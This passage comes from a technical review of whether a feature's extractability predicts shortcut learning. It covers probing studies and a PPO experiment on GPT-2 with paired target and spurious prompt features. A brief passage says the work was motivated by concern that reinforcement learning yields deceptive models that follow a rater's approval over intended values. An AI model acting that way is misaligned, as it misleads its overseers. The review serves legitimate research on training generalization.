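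The strength of the result also depends on the scoring method. In an online summary, Lovering and colleagues correlate the ratio with the average F-score, where a positive correlation supports the hypothesis. GPT-2's correlation is then much stronger, at 0.73, and BERT's is 0.79, but the GloVe network's falls to 0.14. When they replaced MDL with a similar measure based on validation loss, BERT's correlation with the evidence threshold weakened from −0.82 to −0.64, and the GloVe network's disappeared. The pre-trained models show the expected relationship under all three methods, which is better evidence than any single coefficient.

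Lovering and colleagues say that they have not shown the relationship to be causal. A feature that appears prominently throughout a text, for example, might be quick to probe and also dominate fine-tuning, without the first causing the second. To test for causation, they suggest training the model on an intermediate task that makes the target feature easier to extract, then checking whether it needs fewer s-only examples. Teaching a model to parse sentences might make grammatical features easier to extract.

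Their results do support the more limited conclusion that checking whether a pre-trained model can detect the target feature isn't enough to predict whether it will rely on it. BERT and T5 learned every target feature in the control runs, but still relied on the spurious feature when it was much easier to detect.

### How much the number depends on the probe

Cruz and colleagues repeated the number-sequence tasks with a small transformer that they trained on rewards. The order of the four ratios stayed the same, but their values changed greatly.

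| Target feature | Ratio for the LSTM (Lovering and colleagues) | Ratio for the transformer (Cruz and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Contains the number 1 | 1.26 | 1.01 |
| Begins with a repeated number | 0.002 | 0.53 |
| Contains two equal numbers in a row | 0.001 | 0.42 |
| First number equals the last | 0.001 | 0.29 |

Both architecture and vocabulary size could explain the difference. A transformer can compare the first and last positions directly, while an LSTM has to carry the first symbol through the whole sequence. Cruz and colleagues used only the ten digits, so there are ten ways for the first and last numbers to match, and a network can learn each one from many examples. Lovering and colleagues used 50,000 symbols. If their 200,000 probing examples were half positive and drew symbols evenly, each symbol would have appeared as a matching pair only about twice. The LSTM therefore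 had to learn a general rule for whether any two symbols are equal, which is much harder.

Some of the gap may reflect the probe's overconfidence rather than the feature's difficulty, because MDL partly measures overconfidence once it exceeds what guessing would need. Guessing needs one bit per label, or 200 kilobits for 200,000 labels, but the LSTM's probe for matching first and last numbers used 398. It had overfitted the small early blocks and then made confident mistakes on the next ones.

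The amount of data also affects the ratio. A probe that quickly learns an easy feature needs almost no bits to encode further labels, while one that never learns a feature needs about one bit for each. In the invented example above, an undetectable target would have taken 1,600 bits, giving a ratio of 146/1,600, or 0.09. With ten times as many labels and the same block sizes at the start, that ratio would fall to about 0.01 or 0.02, although neither feature had become easier or harder to detect. The first block adds the same number of bits to both features, which pulls the ratio towards 1. Without it, the original ratio of 0.19 would be 46/680, or 0.07.

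One therefore can't apply a cut-off from one study, such as "below 0.5, expect a shortcut", to another. The ratio is better suited to ranking feature pairs for one model, with the same probe settings and number of labels. Even then, the order of pairs with similar ratios is uncertain. For the transformer, MDL(t) was 404 ± 80 when the target was a repeated number at the start and 514 ± 111 when the repeat could be anywhere, so a few different seeds might have reversed the order.

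Voita and Titov are more optimistic about stability. They tried ten sizes of probe on ELMo and found that MDL gave consistent results, while accuracy could favour either the real or the random tags depending on the settings. In an example from a companion post, *mdl probes* (2020), ELMo's first layer beat its second by 97.48% to 97.31% in accuracy with one random seed, and lost by 97.38% to 97.48% with another. The layers' MDL scores remained clearly different. But all of these probes were small networks on the same frozen model, so their stability does not carry over to a comparison between an LSTM and a transformer in which every parameter is trainable.

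Immer, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues (2021), in *Probing as Quantifying Inductive Bias*, argue against fixing the probe in advance. A linear probe may be too simple to find a feature that a small neural network detects easily, and on other tasks even a linear probe may overfit. They try a range of probes for each set of activations and choose the one with the highest *model evidence*, which is the probability of the observed labels averaged over the parameter values the probe could have had before training. A probe that is too simple can't fit the labels, while one that is too complex spreads its probability over many other possible labelings, so both score low.

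Across 28 tasks, the best probe varied with the task and the model. Random activations never scored higher than pre-trained ones, whereas ordinary probing sometimes wrongly ranks them higher. This method could help with the overfitting in the number-sequence tasks, since a simpler probe would score higher whenever a complex one overfitted. However, Immer and colleagues used the score to compare sets of activations, not to predict which of two features a fine-tuned model would follow.

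### Other measures of ease

Some researchers speak of *availability* and *predictivity* instead of extractability and evidence, a distinction that Hermann and colleagues introduced in 2024. Predictivity is the share of examples on which a feature gives the right label. In the film case, "film" has a predictivity of 1 and the article has one of $1-p$. Availability is how easily a network can extract and use a feature, and it has no agreed measure.

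In *Sometimes less is more*, Paren (2026) controls availability by constructing features of known difficulty. Each feature is a string of $d$ bits. About half of the bits matter, and the label depends on whether the number of 1s among them is odd or even. The network has to discover which bits matter, and this is harder for longer strings, so $d$ measures availability without a probe.

The experiments show why such a measure is incomplete. With 8,000 training examples, a transformer and a simpler feed-forward network both reliably learned features of up to 16 bits. With ten times as many examples and the same number of updates, the feed-forward network learned features of up to 22 bits, but the transformer got worse. At 18 bits, it was right on only 50.6% of its own training examples, about as good as guessing. Given ten times as many updates, it learned the same feature perfectly, even though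 the string length hadn't changed.

Measuring MDL with the model itself would capture effects like these, but only if the probe's training resembles the fine-tuning it is supposed to predict. A probe that stops too early could make a learnable feature look impossible. (Paren's transformer had about 35 times as many parameters as the feed-forward network, as well as a different learning rate, so the contrast between them is not due to architecture alone.)

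Paren also tested a perfectly predictive feature against five features that were each right only 60% of the time. With 8,000 examples, both networks struggled to use the perfect feature once it had 10 or more bits. But when the weak features were easiest, at two bits each, the networks failed only once the perfect feature had 14 or more bits. If an easier competitor always made the target harder to learn, they would have failed at fewer bits than they did with harder weak features. This result may not apply to the usual kind of shortcut, which is right far more than 60% of the time, but it is a reason for caution when using the ratio outside tested conditions.

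In *What shapes feature representations?*, Hermann and Lampinen (2020) froze image networks with random weights and trained a linear classifier to read an object's color, shape and texture from their upper layers. Color was the easiest to decode, then shape, then texture. They next trained networks on images where two of these features always appeared together, so that either one predicted the label. After training, color was still easier to decode than shape, and shape easier than texture. The less decodable feature in a pair was sometimes harder to decode than it had been before training.

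This result matches the extractability hypothesis, and the order was the same in two architectures, but the evidence comes from only two pairs of features. The outcome measure was also another decoding score, and a network may represent a feature without using it to choose its answer. Hermann and Lampinen did find that an easy feature could sometimes suppress a harder one that predicted the label better, which is closer to a shortcut surviving some counter-examples.

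*Feature strength* takes the opposite approach, using the results of training to infer how easily a model detects each feature. In one set of informal experiments, researchers used 37 features of short passages, such as being in Spanish or containing a false claim. They fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B on passages where two features always went together, then tested it on passages where only one of the two was present. They used the results for hundreds of pairs to give each feature a score, like a chess rating, so that the difference between two scores predicted which feature the model would follow. They calculated a second set of scores for linear probes on frozen activations.

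Each set predicted the winner in over 90% of held-out pairs, but the two sets agreed only weakly, with a rank correlation of about 0.63. The model relied on some features, such as a planted string of random characters, far more in fine-tuning than expected from the frozen probes. Agreement improved when a probe used only the activations at the position where the model was about to answer. If these preliminary results hold up, they support Lovering and colleagues' decision to train the whole model when measuring MDL, since a frozen probe can predict the results of other frozen probes well but those of fine-tuning badly. Feature strength is less useful for forecasting how a model will treat a new feature, because measuring it requires first training the model on that feature in competition with others.

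### What more pre-training changes

Since extractability depends on the model, it can change with further pre-training. Warstadt and colleagues pre-trained 12 versions of RoBERTa from scratch, on between 1 million and 1 billion words, and compared them with the published RoBERTa-base, which was trained on about 30 billion. They fine-tuned each model on the ambiguous tasks described earlier. In one task, the main verb ended in "-ing" in exactly those sentences where "the" came before "a".

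Even models with little pre-training could learn the grammatical features when no superficial feature also fit the labels. When both fit, these models mostly followed the superficial one. Only RoBERTa-base followed the grammatical feature with some regularity, and it needed few or no counter-examples to do so reliably. In general, the more text a model was pre-trained on, the fewer counter-examples it needed.

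Warstadt and colleagues conclude that models learn to represent features early in pre-training but learn which of them matter only much later. Relative extractability could also explain their results. The smaller models may have been able to detect the grammatical features but found the superficial ones much easier to detect, and further pre-training may have closed the gap. If extractability is all that matters, MDL(s)/MDL(t) should rise with pre-training along with the preference for grammar. If the ratio levels off while the preference keeps growing, pre-training must be teaching something that MDL does not measure. Warstadt and colleagues did not measure MDL, so their results fit either explanation. The comparison with RoBERTa-base is also imperfect, because its training text came from a wider range of sources, including news and web pages.

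On either account, a measurement from one stage of training may not hold at a later stage. Researchers who want to predict the outcome of fine-tuning should therefore probe the exact version of the model they will fine-tune. Cruz and colleagues did this for the smaller GPT-2 model in their experiments by measuring MDL on the version already trained on film reviews. The ratio for the film labels was 0.65, so the model could detect the article more easily than the noun.

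## What happened when GPT-2 was trained on rewards

If the extractability hypothesis holds for training on rewards, the ratio of 0.65 for the film labels implies that GPT-2 should lean towards the article when the training prompts give it no reason to prefer the noun. A modest number of counter-examples should change that. Cruz and colleagues tested predictions of this kind on six pairs of features, in what appears to be the first direct test of both hypotheses under reinforcement learning.

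### The experiment

They fine-tuned the smallest GPT-2 with PPO, starting from the version already trained on film reviews. The model continued each 16-token prompt for 48 tokens. A separate network, trained to tell positive reviews from negative ones, scored the prompt and continuation together, so a quarter of the scored text came from the prompt. The model was rewarded for positive text if the target feature was present and for negative text if it was absent. One run covered 51,200 prompts in 200 batches of 256, or about two passes through the training set.

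| Task | Target feature | Spurious feature | MDL(s) | MDL(t) | MDL(s)/MDL(t) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Space count | even number of spaces in the first 11 tokens | hyphen at the start | 171 ± 9 | 907 ± 12 | 0.19 |
| Score | high rating out of ten | the word "review" | 117 ± 8 | 207 ± 10 | 0.57 |
| Film | the word "film" | the article "A" | 113 ± 5 | 174 ± 12 | 0.65 |
| Dollar after hash | dollar sign | hash sign | 169 ± 9 | 127 ± 5 | 1.33 |
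| Dollar before hash | dollar sign | hash sign | 169 ± 9 | 107 ± 8 | 1.58 |
| Hyphen | hyphen at the start | even number of spaces in the first 11 tokens | 897 ± 12 | 159 ± 10 | 5.64 |

The six tasks use only four combinations of features. The hyphen task is the space-count task with the roles swapped, and the two dollar tasks differ only in the order of the symbols when both are present. This overlap provides a check on the measurements. The hyphen scores 171 in one role and 159 in the other, and the space count scores 907 and 897, so the probe's scores are similar when the comparison changes.

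It also means that there are fewer independent tests than the table suggests.

### Training without counter-examples

At $p=0$, the evidence comes from the s-only and t-only test prompts, where a model earns high reward by following the target feature and low reward by following the spurious one. Cruz and colleagues found that average reward on these prompts rose with the ratio, as the extractability hypothesis predicts. They call the correlation statistically significant but give no coefficient. The hypothesis is about feature pairs, and there are only six, so the confidence band on their fitted curve is too narrow if the fit treats separate runs of one task as independent observations.

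The hyphen and space-count tasks give the clearest result. When the hyphen determined the reward, the model learned to follow it even with no counter-examples in training, and did well even on t-only prompts. When the space count determined the reward, the model did badly on s-only prompts, where the hyphen appears alone. Both tasks use the same two features, so the wording of the prompts can't explain this difference.

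The test isn't very demanding, though, because Cruz and colleagues designed the space count to be "practically unextractable", and a model can hardly follow a feature it cannot detect. The more interesting claim is about cases where the model can detect both features but one is easier to detect. Only the four tasks in the middle of the table bear on that claim. They fall on the predicted sides of 1, with the model earning high s-only reward at $p=0$ in the two dollar tasks but not in the film and score tasks.

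There are two reasons to discount the dollar tasks. The first is how Cruz and colleagues measured the ratio. For MDL(s), the probe had to distinguish a prompt with a hash sign from one with no symbol, but for MDL(t), it had to distinguish a prompt with both a hash and a dollar sign from one with a hash sign alone. A more even comparison would test a lone dollar sign against no symbol, and there is little reason to expect a lone dollar sign to be much easier to detect than a lone hash. The MDL was 169 for a lone hash and between 159 and 171 for a lone hyphen. If the MDL for a lone dollar sign were also near 170, the ratio would be about 1, and the hypothesis would predict no preference.

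The other reason is that high reward on s-only prompts doesn't by itself show a preference for the dollar sign. A model that requires both symbols also earns high reward on those prompts, even though it treats the symbols exactly alike. In these tasks, the model's t-only responses fell short of the best policy, which is consistent with requiring both symbols.

### Adding counter-examples

Cruz and colleagues then raised the share of s-only prompts in steps up to 0.5. The harder the target feature was to detect relative to the spurious one, the more counter-examples the model needed to do well on s-only test prompts. The last column of this table comes from matching their description of the results to the candidate rules set out earlier, and isn't their own classification.

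| Task | Ratio | Lowest $p$ with high s-only reward | t-only prompts | Rule that fits best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Space count | 0.19 | 0.5 | not learned | $s$ at low $p$, always negative at 0.5 |
| Score | 0.57 | 0.05 | improve as $p$ rises | $t$, once $p$ is high enough |
| Film | 0.65 | 0.01 | not learned | $t$ and $s$ |
| Dollar after hash | 1.33 | 0 | not learned | $t$ and $s$ |
| Dollar before hash | 1.58 | 0 | not learned | $t$ and $s$ |
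| Hyphen | 5.64 | 0 | high even at $p=0$ | $t$ |

"Not learned" here means that training did not lead the model to the best policy on those prompts. Cruz and colleagues don't give a numerical cut-off for "high" reward, so the thresholds are read from a graph.

The film result is encouraging because removing the shortcut took few examples. At $p=0.01$, the training set contains 246 prompts labelled "A movie review:", and the model responds to such prompts about 512 times in the whole run, or between two and three times per batch. That was enough to stop it from writing praise after the article alone. The score task needed $p=0.05$, or about 2,560 responses.

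The order of these thresholds fits the idea that *relative* extractability sets the amount of evidence needed. But the film and score ratios differ by 0.08, and each has a standard deviation of 0.05, so a few different random seeds for the probe might have reversed the order of the two tasks. The space-count task seems to supply the strongest evidence for the trend, because its ratio is much lower and its threshold much higher, but on that task the model learned something other than the target feature.

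### The collapse on "both" prompts

In the space-count task, when reward on s-only prompts became high, reward on prompts with both features fell sharply. The model had started answering every prompt with negative text, which is correct for s-only prompts and prompts with neither feature but wrong for the rest.

Cruz and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning is less likely than supervised training to reach the best policy. When $p$ is high, few training prompts contain the target feature, and if the feature is also hard to detect, the model may learn to behave as though it were always absent.

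Some arithmetic, which is not in their paper, explains why this particular policy wins and roughly when. Suppose a correct response earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0. The shortcut is right on the both and neither groups, and the constant negative answer is right on the neither and s-only groups:

$$\text{shortcut} = \frac{1-p}{2} + \frac{1-p}{2} = 1-p, \qquad \text{always negative} = \frac{1-p}{2} + p = \frac{1+p}{2}$$

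The constant answer therefore overtakes the shortcut at $p=1/3$ and scores 0.75 to the shortcut's 0.5 at $p=0.5$. Cruz and colleagues report results at $p=0.2$ and $p=0.5$, and the model's s-only reward in this task became high only at 0.5, which is consistent with the calculated crossover.

The classifier's scores are not really 0 or 1, but this matters less than one might expect. If a correct response earns $h$ and a wrong one earns $l$, the shortcut's lead over the constant answer is

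$$(h-l)\,\frac{1-3p}{2}$$

which still changes sign at one third. The crossing point would move if negative text were easier to produce than positive text, or if the two paid differently. It would also move if the penalty for drifting from the starting model fell more heavily on one policy than on the other.

A model that can detect the hyphen but not the number of spaces has to choose its answer from the hyphen alone. Prompts without a hyphen always call for negative text. Among prompts with one, the share that call for positive text is $(1-p)/(1+p)$, which falls below half once $p$ exceeds one third. Above that value, the model's best policy is to always write negative text, and longer training on the same prompts would not improve on it.

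This also limits what a developer can gain by adding more s-only prompts. A model that learns the target feature earns 1 on this scale, so its advantage over the best policy that ignores the target is $p$ when $p$ is at most $1/3$ and $(1-p)/2$ above that. The advantage peaks at $p=1/3$ and falls to 0.25 at $p=0.5$.

The two explanations are compatible, since a model might fail to detect the target either because it can't or because training gave it too few useful examples. Training on a mixture of 50% both, 25% neither and 25% s-only, which Cruz and colleagues didn't try, could distinguish them. Positive and negative text would each be right half the time, so the constant answer would earn 0.5, while the shortcut would earn 0.75. If the model can't detect the space count, it should go back to following the hyphen. If the target was too rare, having it in half of the prompts should help the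 model learn it.

It is also unclear how much of the collapse reinforcement learning caused. In supervised training, Lovering and colleagues saw only low and stable error on "both" examples in their language tasks. But they did not design their target features to be undetectable, and BERT and T5 could learn each one in isolation. A supervised model given the space-count task might also have learned to answer "negative" every time.

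Whatever caused the collapse, the threshold of 0.5 is where the model switched from the shortcut to a constant answer. It doesn't measure how many counter-examples GPT-2 would need to learn to count spaces. Without that threshold, support for the evidence hypothesis comes from the film and score tasks in this set and the tasks that needed no counter-examples.

### Why the t-only results were mixed

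Training without t-only prompts was consistent with both the rule "$t$" and the rule "$t$ and $s$", and the model learned different rules in different tasks. In the score task, reward on t-only prompts rose with $p$, so the model had learned to write positive text after "8/10:", although it had seen high ratings only in labels such as "8/10 review:". In the film task, it did not generalize to t-only prompts.

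Cruz and colleagues suggest that the fixed tokens and positions in the score labels, described earlier, caused the difference. The film task's t-only label also contains the unfamiliar token "Film".

Another possible reason, which the paper doesn't discuss, is that the starting model may have been inclined to write positive text after a high rating before it received any reward. It was trained on film reviews, and people who write "9/10" usually go on to praise the film. No such link exists for a dollar sign or an even number of spaces. If so, the target feature in the score task was not only easy to detect, but also one the model was ready to use in the rewarded way, and MDL would not measure that second advantage. Testing the starting model on "8/10:" and "2/10:" would show whether this explanation is right.

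The choice of which runs to keep may have made the t-only results look worse. By dropping runs that earned low reward on "neither" prompts, Cruz and colleagues favoured models that lean towards negative text, which would tend to raise average reward on s-only prompts and lower it on t-only prompts. They defend the practice by saying that developers normally keep only fine-tuned models that improve on the original. That is a fair point about deployment, but they do not report how many runs they dropped, so it is hard to judge the size of the effect.

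### The digit task

The appendix reports a cleaner version of the experiment, with a four-layer transformer of 15 million parameters in place of GPT-2. The prompt is ten digits and the response is five. The model should write an increasing sequence if the target feature is present and a decreasing one if it is absent. The reward is the fraction of the four steps between neighbouring digits that go in the right direction, so 1 3 4 8 9 gets a reward of 1 when the target is present and 0 when it is absent. The spurious feature is the presence of a 2, as it was for Lovering and colleagues.

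When the target was the presence of a 1, the two features were about equally easy to detect, with MDLs of 213 and 214, and the model earned a reward above 0.9 at $p=0.1$. When the target was whether the first digit equals the last, the target was harder to detect than the spurious feature, with an MDL of 741 compared with 215. At $p=0.1$, the model did not earn high reward on s-only or t-only prompts, and it needed substantially more counter-examples to approach the best policy.

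This is good support for the combined prediction, because a random string of digits has fewer distracting properties than a film review. Average rewards near 0.5 are still ambiguous, because different behaviors can produce them. A model that writes 2 5 8 6 1, with two steps up and two down, earns 0.5 on every prompt, and a model that picks a direction at random and sticks to it also averages 0.5.

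With supervised training, the corresponding classifier made no errors at $p=0.001$, a hundredth of the share that Cruz and colleagues cite for a reward above 0.9. This does not establish that training on rewards requires a hundred times as much counter-evidence, because Cruz and colleagues do not state that the model failed at every lower share, and the two studies differ in architecture, vocabulary and measure of success.

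Cruz and colleagues note two differences from the supervised results. Reward varied more on the neither and both groups, and the models did worse on t-only prompts when the target was hard to detect. They also saw the collapse on "both" prompts again, for hard targets at high $p$. Lovering and colleagues' classifiers all eventually learned to detect the same kinds of target on "both" examples, so the digit task is better evidence than the space count that training on rewards contributes to the problem. The evidence would be stronger if someone trained the same transformer on labels.

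### Toxicity and a larger GPT-2

Cruz and colleagues repeated the experiment with toxicity instead of sentiment to see whether the pattern still held. They used prompts of 8 tokens and responses of 24.

| Toxicity task | MDL(s) | MDL(t) | MDL(s)/MDL(t) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Space count (target) against hyphen | 245 ± 30 | 829 ± 25 | 0.29 |
| High score against the word "prompt" | 96 ± 15 | 216 ± 13 | 0.45 |
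| Space at the start against full stop | 282 ± 31 | 137 ± 24 | 2.06 |
| Hyphen against space count | 851 ± 33 | 249 ± 30 | 3.42 |

GPT-2-large was also trained on three of the sentiment tasks (space count, film and hyphen). Average reward at $p=0$ again rose with the ratio on both the s-only and t-only prompts.

Neither result is strong statistical evidence alone. Four tasks can be ranked in 24 ways, so a perfect match with the predicted order would happen by chance about 4% of the time. With three tasks, it would happen one time in six. The results are more useful as repetitions of the main result, since the same direction appears with another reward and another model.

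Cruz and colleagues lacked the hardware to measure MDL for GPT-2-large, so they reused the values from the smaller model. This fits poorly with the hypothesis that extractability depends on the model. The ratios for the three tasks are 0.19, 0.65 and 5.64, far enough apart that their order is probably the same for both models. The film ratio is the most doubtful, because a larger model might detect the noun as easily as the article, which would change the prediction.

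### What survives these limits

The best-supported finding is that a model trained on rewards can learn to follow an easily detected feature instead of the one that decides the reward, when the two go together in training. The clearest example is the space-count task, where GPT-2, trained without counter-examples, followed the hyphen although the number of spaces decided the reward. Results from the film and score tasks show that a small share of counter-examples, 1% to 5%, can be enough to stop a model from relying on the spurious feature alone, provided the model can detect the target reasonably well.

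The evidence for a smooth relationship between the ratio and the outcome is weaker. The tasks at the two ends of the scale involve a feature that GPT-2 can hardly detect, and the ratios above 1 for the dollar tasks may be artifacts of the comparison used to measure them. The results therefore show little about what happens as a target gradually becomes easier.

The experiment also does not show that extractability *causes* the preference. Cruz and colleagues chose features that happened to differ in MDL, but the features also differ in other ways. The hyphen appears in one place at the start of the prompt, while the spaces are spread over 11 tokens. Swapping the two features' roles changes which one earns the reward, but not how easy each is to detect. A causal test would vary how easy a feature is to detect while keeping the kind of feature fixed, as Paren did in supervised training. The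 intermediate training task that Lovering and colleagues proposed would be another way to test causation.

Cruz and colleagues tested one pair of features at a time, but real training prompts contain many features at once. If a model stops relying on the article, it might start relying on the capital letter, or on some other property that nobody has measured.

The models are also small and old. AI Safety Hub, whose 12-week programme for new researchers produced the study, notes in its summary that the largest model had 774 million parameters and that the reinforcement learning stage was short compared with pre-training. If that stage were long enough, a model might learn new features or relearn old ones, and a measurement taken before it would then be out of date.

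*Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* (2026) offers some indirect reassurance on that last point. It compares the internal features of Qwen models, including one with 7 billion parameters, before and after fine-tuning. Each feature gets a score from 0 (only the original model has it) to 1 (only the fine-tuned model has it). Many features scored near 0 or 1 after supervised fine-tuning, but very few did after reinforcement learning, so it had mostly kept the original features. If that is typical, what a model can detect before training on rewards should remain a fair guide to what it can detect afterwards, though this doesn't imply that the model will use the easiest feature.

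AI Safety Hub says the study was motivated by a worry that reinforcement learning could produce deceptive models. One reader of its summary took the result as hopeful evidence that fine-tuning is likely to make pre-trained models pursue human values, since they already understand them. The experiment gives little support for this. The conclusion requires human values to be easier for a model to detect than whatever else earns the same reward, such as a human rater's approval, and nobody measured whether they are.

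### Later experiments

As of October 2026, no one appears to have published a direct replication. The closest later experiment is Yang and colleagues' study of tool use. They trained a larger model with GRPO and planted cues in the prompts, but did not measure how easily the model detects each cue. Other studies test parts of the finding.

*Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* (Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues, 2025) compared the effects of 10% and 90% spurious correlation on mathematical reasoning, following constrained instructions, and answering questions from documents. The study used supervised fine-tuning and two methods that learn from human preferences without sampling new responses during training, direct preference optimisation (DPO) and Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO). Models often did worse at the 90% level, as the evidence hypothesis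 would suggest, but not always, and no method was the most robust in all conditions.

A correlation in the training data doesn't guarantee a shortcut under reinforcement learning. *When a Data Artifact Isn't a Shortcut* (2026) used GRPO to train a policy on multiple-choice questions with a known artifact from how they were constructed, and found no sign that the policy had learned to exploit it. The run lasted 60 steps on a single 16-gigabyte graphics card, with one seed per condition. As the paper acknowledges, this is evidence against a shortcut that is learned quickly, but one might still appear with much longer training.

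*Correlation or Causation* (2025) reports that reliance on spurious features falls during reinforcement learning, but this doesn't necessarily contradict Cruz and colleagues. In one series of models, its measure of reliance dropped from 39% to about 17% over 2,000 steps. The paper uses "spurious features" to mean unreliable influences on a model's chain of reasoning, and tracks them as models train on problems with checkable answers. Cruz and colleagues deliberately paired a feature of the prompt with the reward. Training could well reduce accidental influences that don't help a model earn reward while strengthening a cue that does.

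The thresholds of 1% and 5% may also depend on the size of the training set. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) argues that, in supervised learning, a model's preference between features shifts with the amount of data. This may be because a shortcut takes few bits to describe but needs extra bits for every counter-example, while the target feature takes more bits to describe but has no exceptions. At $p=0.05$, a set of 24,576 prompts contains about 1,229 exceptions and a set ten times as large contains about 12,290, so the same percentage counts more against the shortcut in the larger set. It is uncertain whether this carries over to rewards, because a model trained on rewards learns from a counter-example only through the responses it samples.

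## Why counter-examples can go unnoticed when training on rewards

A model trained on rewards may learn very little from the counter-examples in its training set, because it learns only from the responses it writes. Suppose a model has begun to write praise whenever a label contains "A", and the next prompt is "A movie review:". If it writes praise eight times and scores 0 each time, it can't learn from those scores that criticism would have scored 1.

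### Labels and rewards as training signals

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, set the two training objectives side by side. Supervised training changes the model's parameters $\theta$ in the first of these directions, and reinforcement learning in the second:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \text{data}}\bigl[\nabla_\theta \log \pi(y \mid x)\bigr] \qquad\qquad \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\bigl[A(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi(y \mid x)\bigr]$$

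The second expression is the *policy gradient*. Here the response $y$ comes from the model itself, and its advantage $A$ sets the sign and size of the update. In GRPO, the advantage of response $i$ in a group with rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$ is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

If all the responses to a prompt get the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt. This can happen even when every response succeeds, for instance when an agent runs a needless search and still answers correctly.

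PPO compares each outcome with a prediction from its value function, so it can make praise less likely even if every sampled response was praise. But most of the lost probability goes to other praising responses, which score just as badly. Subtracting the prediction doesn't change the policy gradient on average over samples.

A simplified case shows the size of the difference. Suppose the model can only write praise or criticism, and a single adjustable number $z$ sets the probability $u = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ of the response that earns the reward. A label pushes $z$ up by an amount proportional to $1-u$. A reward of 1 or 0 pushes it up, on average, by $u(1-u)$. When $u$ is 1%, the label's push is 0.99 and the reward's is 0.0099. Following these pushes in small steps, it takes about 19 times as long to get from 1% to 50% with rewards as with labels. From 5%, it takes about 6 times as long. (This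 calculation and the next one are not from the papers.)

Training on rewards also makes a low $u$ more likely. Suppose a model detects the article but not the noun, and $p=0.05$, so that 90% of the training labels with "A" call for praise. Supervised training would lead it to match the data, writing praise after "A" 90% of the time and criticism 10% of the time. Training on rewards pushes it towards praise every time, because praise gets a higher reward on average. Only the penalty for drift, or the end of training, stops the model from giving up criticism altogether. As the shortcut gets stronger, the model samples fewer responses that could count against it.

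### Nominal and effective evidence

In a group of eight responses, the chance that at least one earns the reward is $1-(1-u)^8$. If a model that has adopted the shortcut gives the rewarded response to s-only prompts 1% of the time, about 7.7% of groups contain a success. At 5%, about 34% do. The next table gives the share of groups with mixed rewards, assuming independent responses and rewards of 0 or 1. The last column multiplies that share by $p$ to give the share of training prompts that are s-only and produce mixed rewards, which one might call the *effective evidence*.

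| Chance of the rewarded response | Mixed groups of 8 | Mixed groups of 16 | Mixed groups of 64 | Effective evidence at $p=0.05$, groups of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.8% | 1.6% | 6.2% | 0.04% |
| 1% | 7.7% | 14.9% | 47.4% | 0.39% |
| 5% | 33.7% | 56.0% | 96.2% | 1.7% |
| 20% | 83.2% | 97.2% | nearly 100% | 4.2% |

A developer who makes 5% of the prompts s-only may therefore benefit from far fewer than that. The shortfall depends on both the model and the data, and it changes during training. A model that starts with $u$ near 50% produces mixed groups over 99% of the time, so counter-examples have the most effect before the model comes to rely on the shortcut. Even later, one success can start a recovery, because it raises $u$ and makes the next success more likely.

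The GPT-2 experiments did not test this inference. They used PPO with graded scores from a classifier, so two continuations that both praised the film could still earn slightly different rewards. In the film task, a nominal share of 1% was enough to remove the shortcut, which suggests that the model still wrote some criticism after "A movie review:". The collapse on "both" prompts might involve the same problem in reverse, since a model that writes negative text after every prompt rarely samples the praise that those prompts reward.

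### Evidence that low reward variance slows learning

In the two-response example, $u(1-u)$ is also the variance of the reward. Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, prove a more general result. Let $V(x)$ be the expected reward on prompt $x$, and $\sigma(x)$ the standard deviation of the reward over the model's own responses. Then

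$$\lVert \nabla_\theta V(x) \rVert \le 6\,L\,\gamma(x)\,\sigma(x)^{2/3}$$

where $L$ is the length of the response in tokens and $\gamma(x)$ measures how strongly the model's outputs react to changes in its parameters. As the rewards become more alike, the gradient shrinks towards zero, however bad the responses are. The same holds for PPO at the start of each round of updates. An optimiser that rescales the gradient doesn't solve the problem, because it rescales the whole batch and prompts with little variance still contribute little compared with the rest.

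The theorem does not cover GRPO's division by the standard deviation, which restores some of the lost push. In the two-response example with groups of eight, the average push at $u=1\%$ is about 0.026 with the division and 0.0099 without it. Both are far below the 0.99 from training on the label.

Razin and colleagues separated this problem from sampling error by using classification tasks with few enough labels to calculate the expected gradient exactly. They first trained networks to spread their predictions over several labels for each example, then rewarded only one label. For some examples, the network had learned not to give the rewarded label. Training on rewards failed to reach high reward on those examples in a reasonable time, while supervised training reached it quickly. The same happened with a small image network, a larger one and a small version of BERT. For linear models, they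 also prove that the time needed grows at least in proportion to $1/\sigma^2$ when training on rewards, but no faster than $\ln(1/\sigma)$ with supervised training.

The problem also appeared in ordinary text tasks. In three of the seven datasets in a standard benchmark, many prompts had low rewards with almost no variance. On one of these datasets, NarrativeQA, a short phase of supervised training before PPO raised the reward it reached from 0.10 to 0.54. Raising the learning rate or making sampling more random did not help. A supervised phase with labels for only 1% of the prompts and 40% of the usual steps gave 96% of the reward reached with the full phase.

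GPT-2 did not have this problem on the benchmark's film reviews, which is another reason not to assume that the problem affected Cruz and colleagues' film task. But Razin and colleagues measured the variance before training on rewards, when no shortcut had formed. They say that gradients may vanish when training has to reverse a model's existing behavior. A shortcut learned earlier in the same run would be such a behavior, though their experiments do not include one.

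Clay and colleagues show more directly how much the starting probability matters. Qwen2-7B, which learned their film quotation, began with a 3.5% probability of producing it and still spent about 40 steps on a plateau before its reward climbed. Qwen3-1.7B began at about 0.5% and reached only 10%. They call this a complete failure, which is too strong for a twentyfold rise, but the model had not learned to produce the line reliably.

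Those two models differ in more than their starting probability, so it is better to compare versions of the same model. After supervised training raised Qwen3-1.7B's starting probability to 14%, the same reward raised the probability to 98.7%. Training Qwen2-7B to avoid the line instead reduced its rate to zero, where it stayed.

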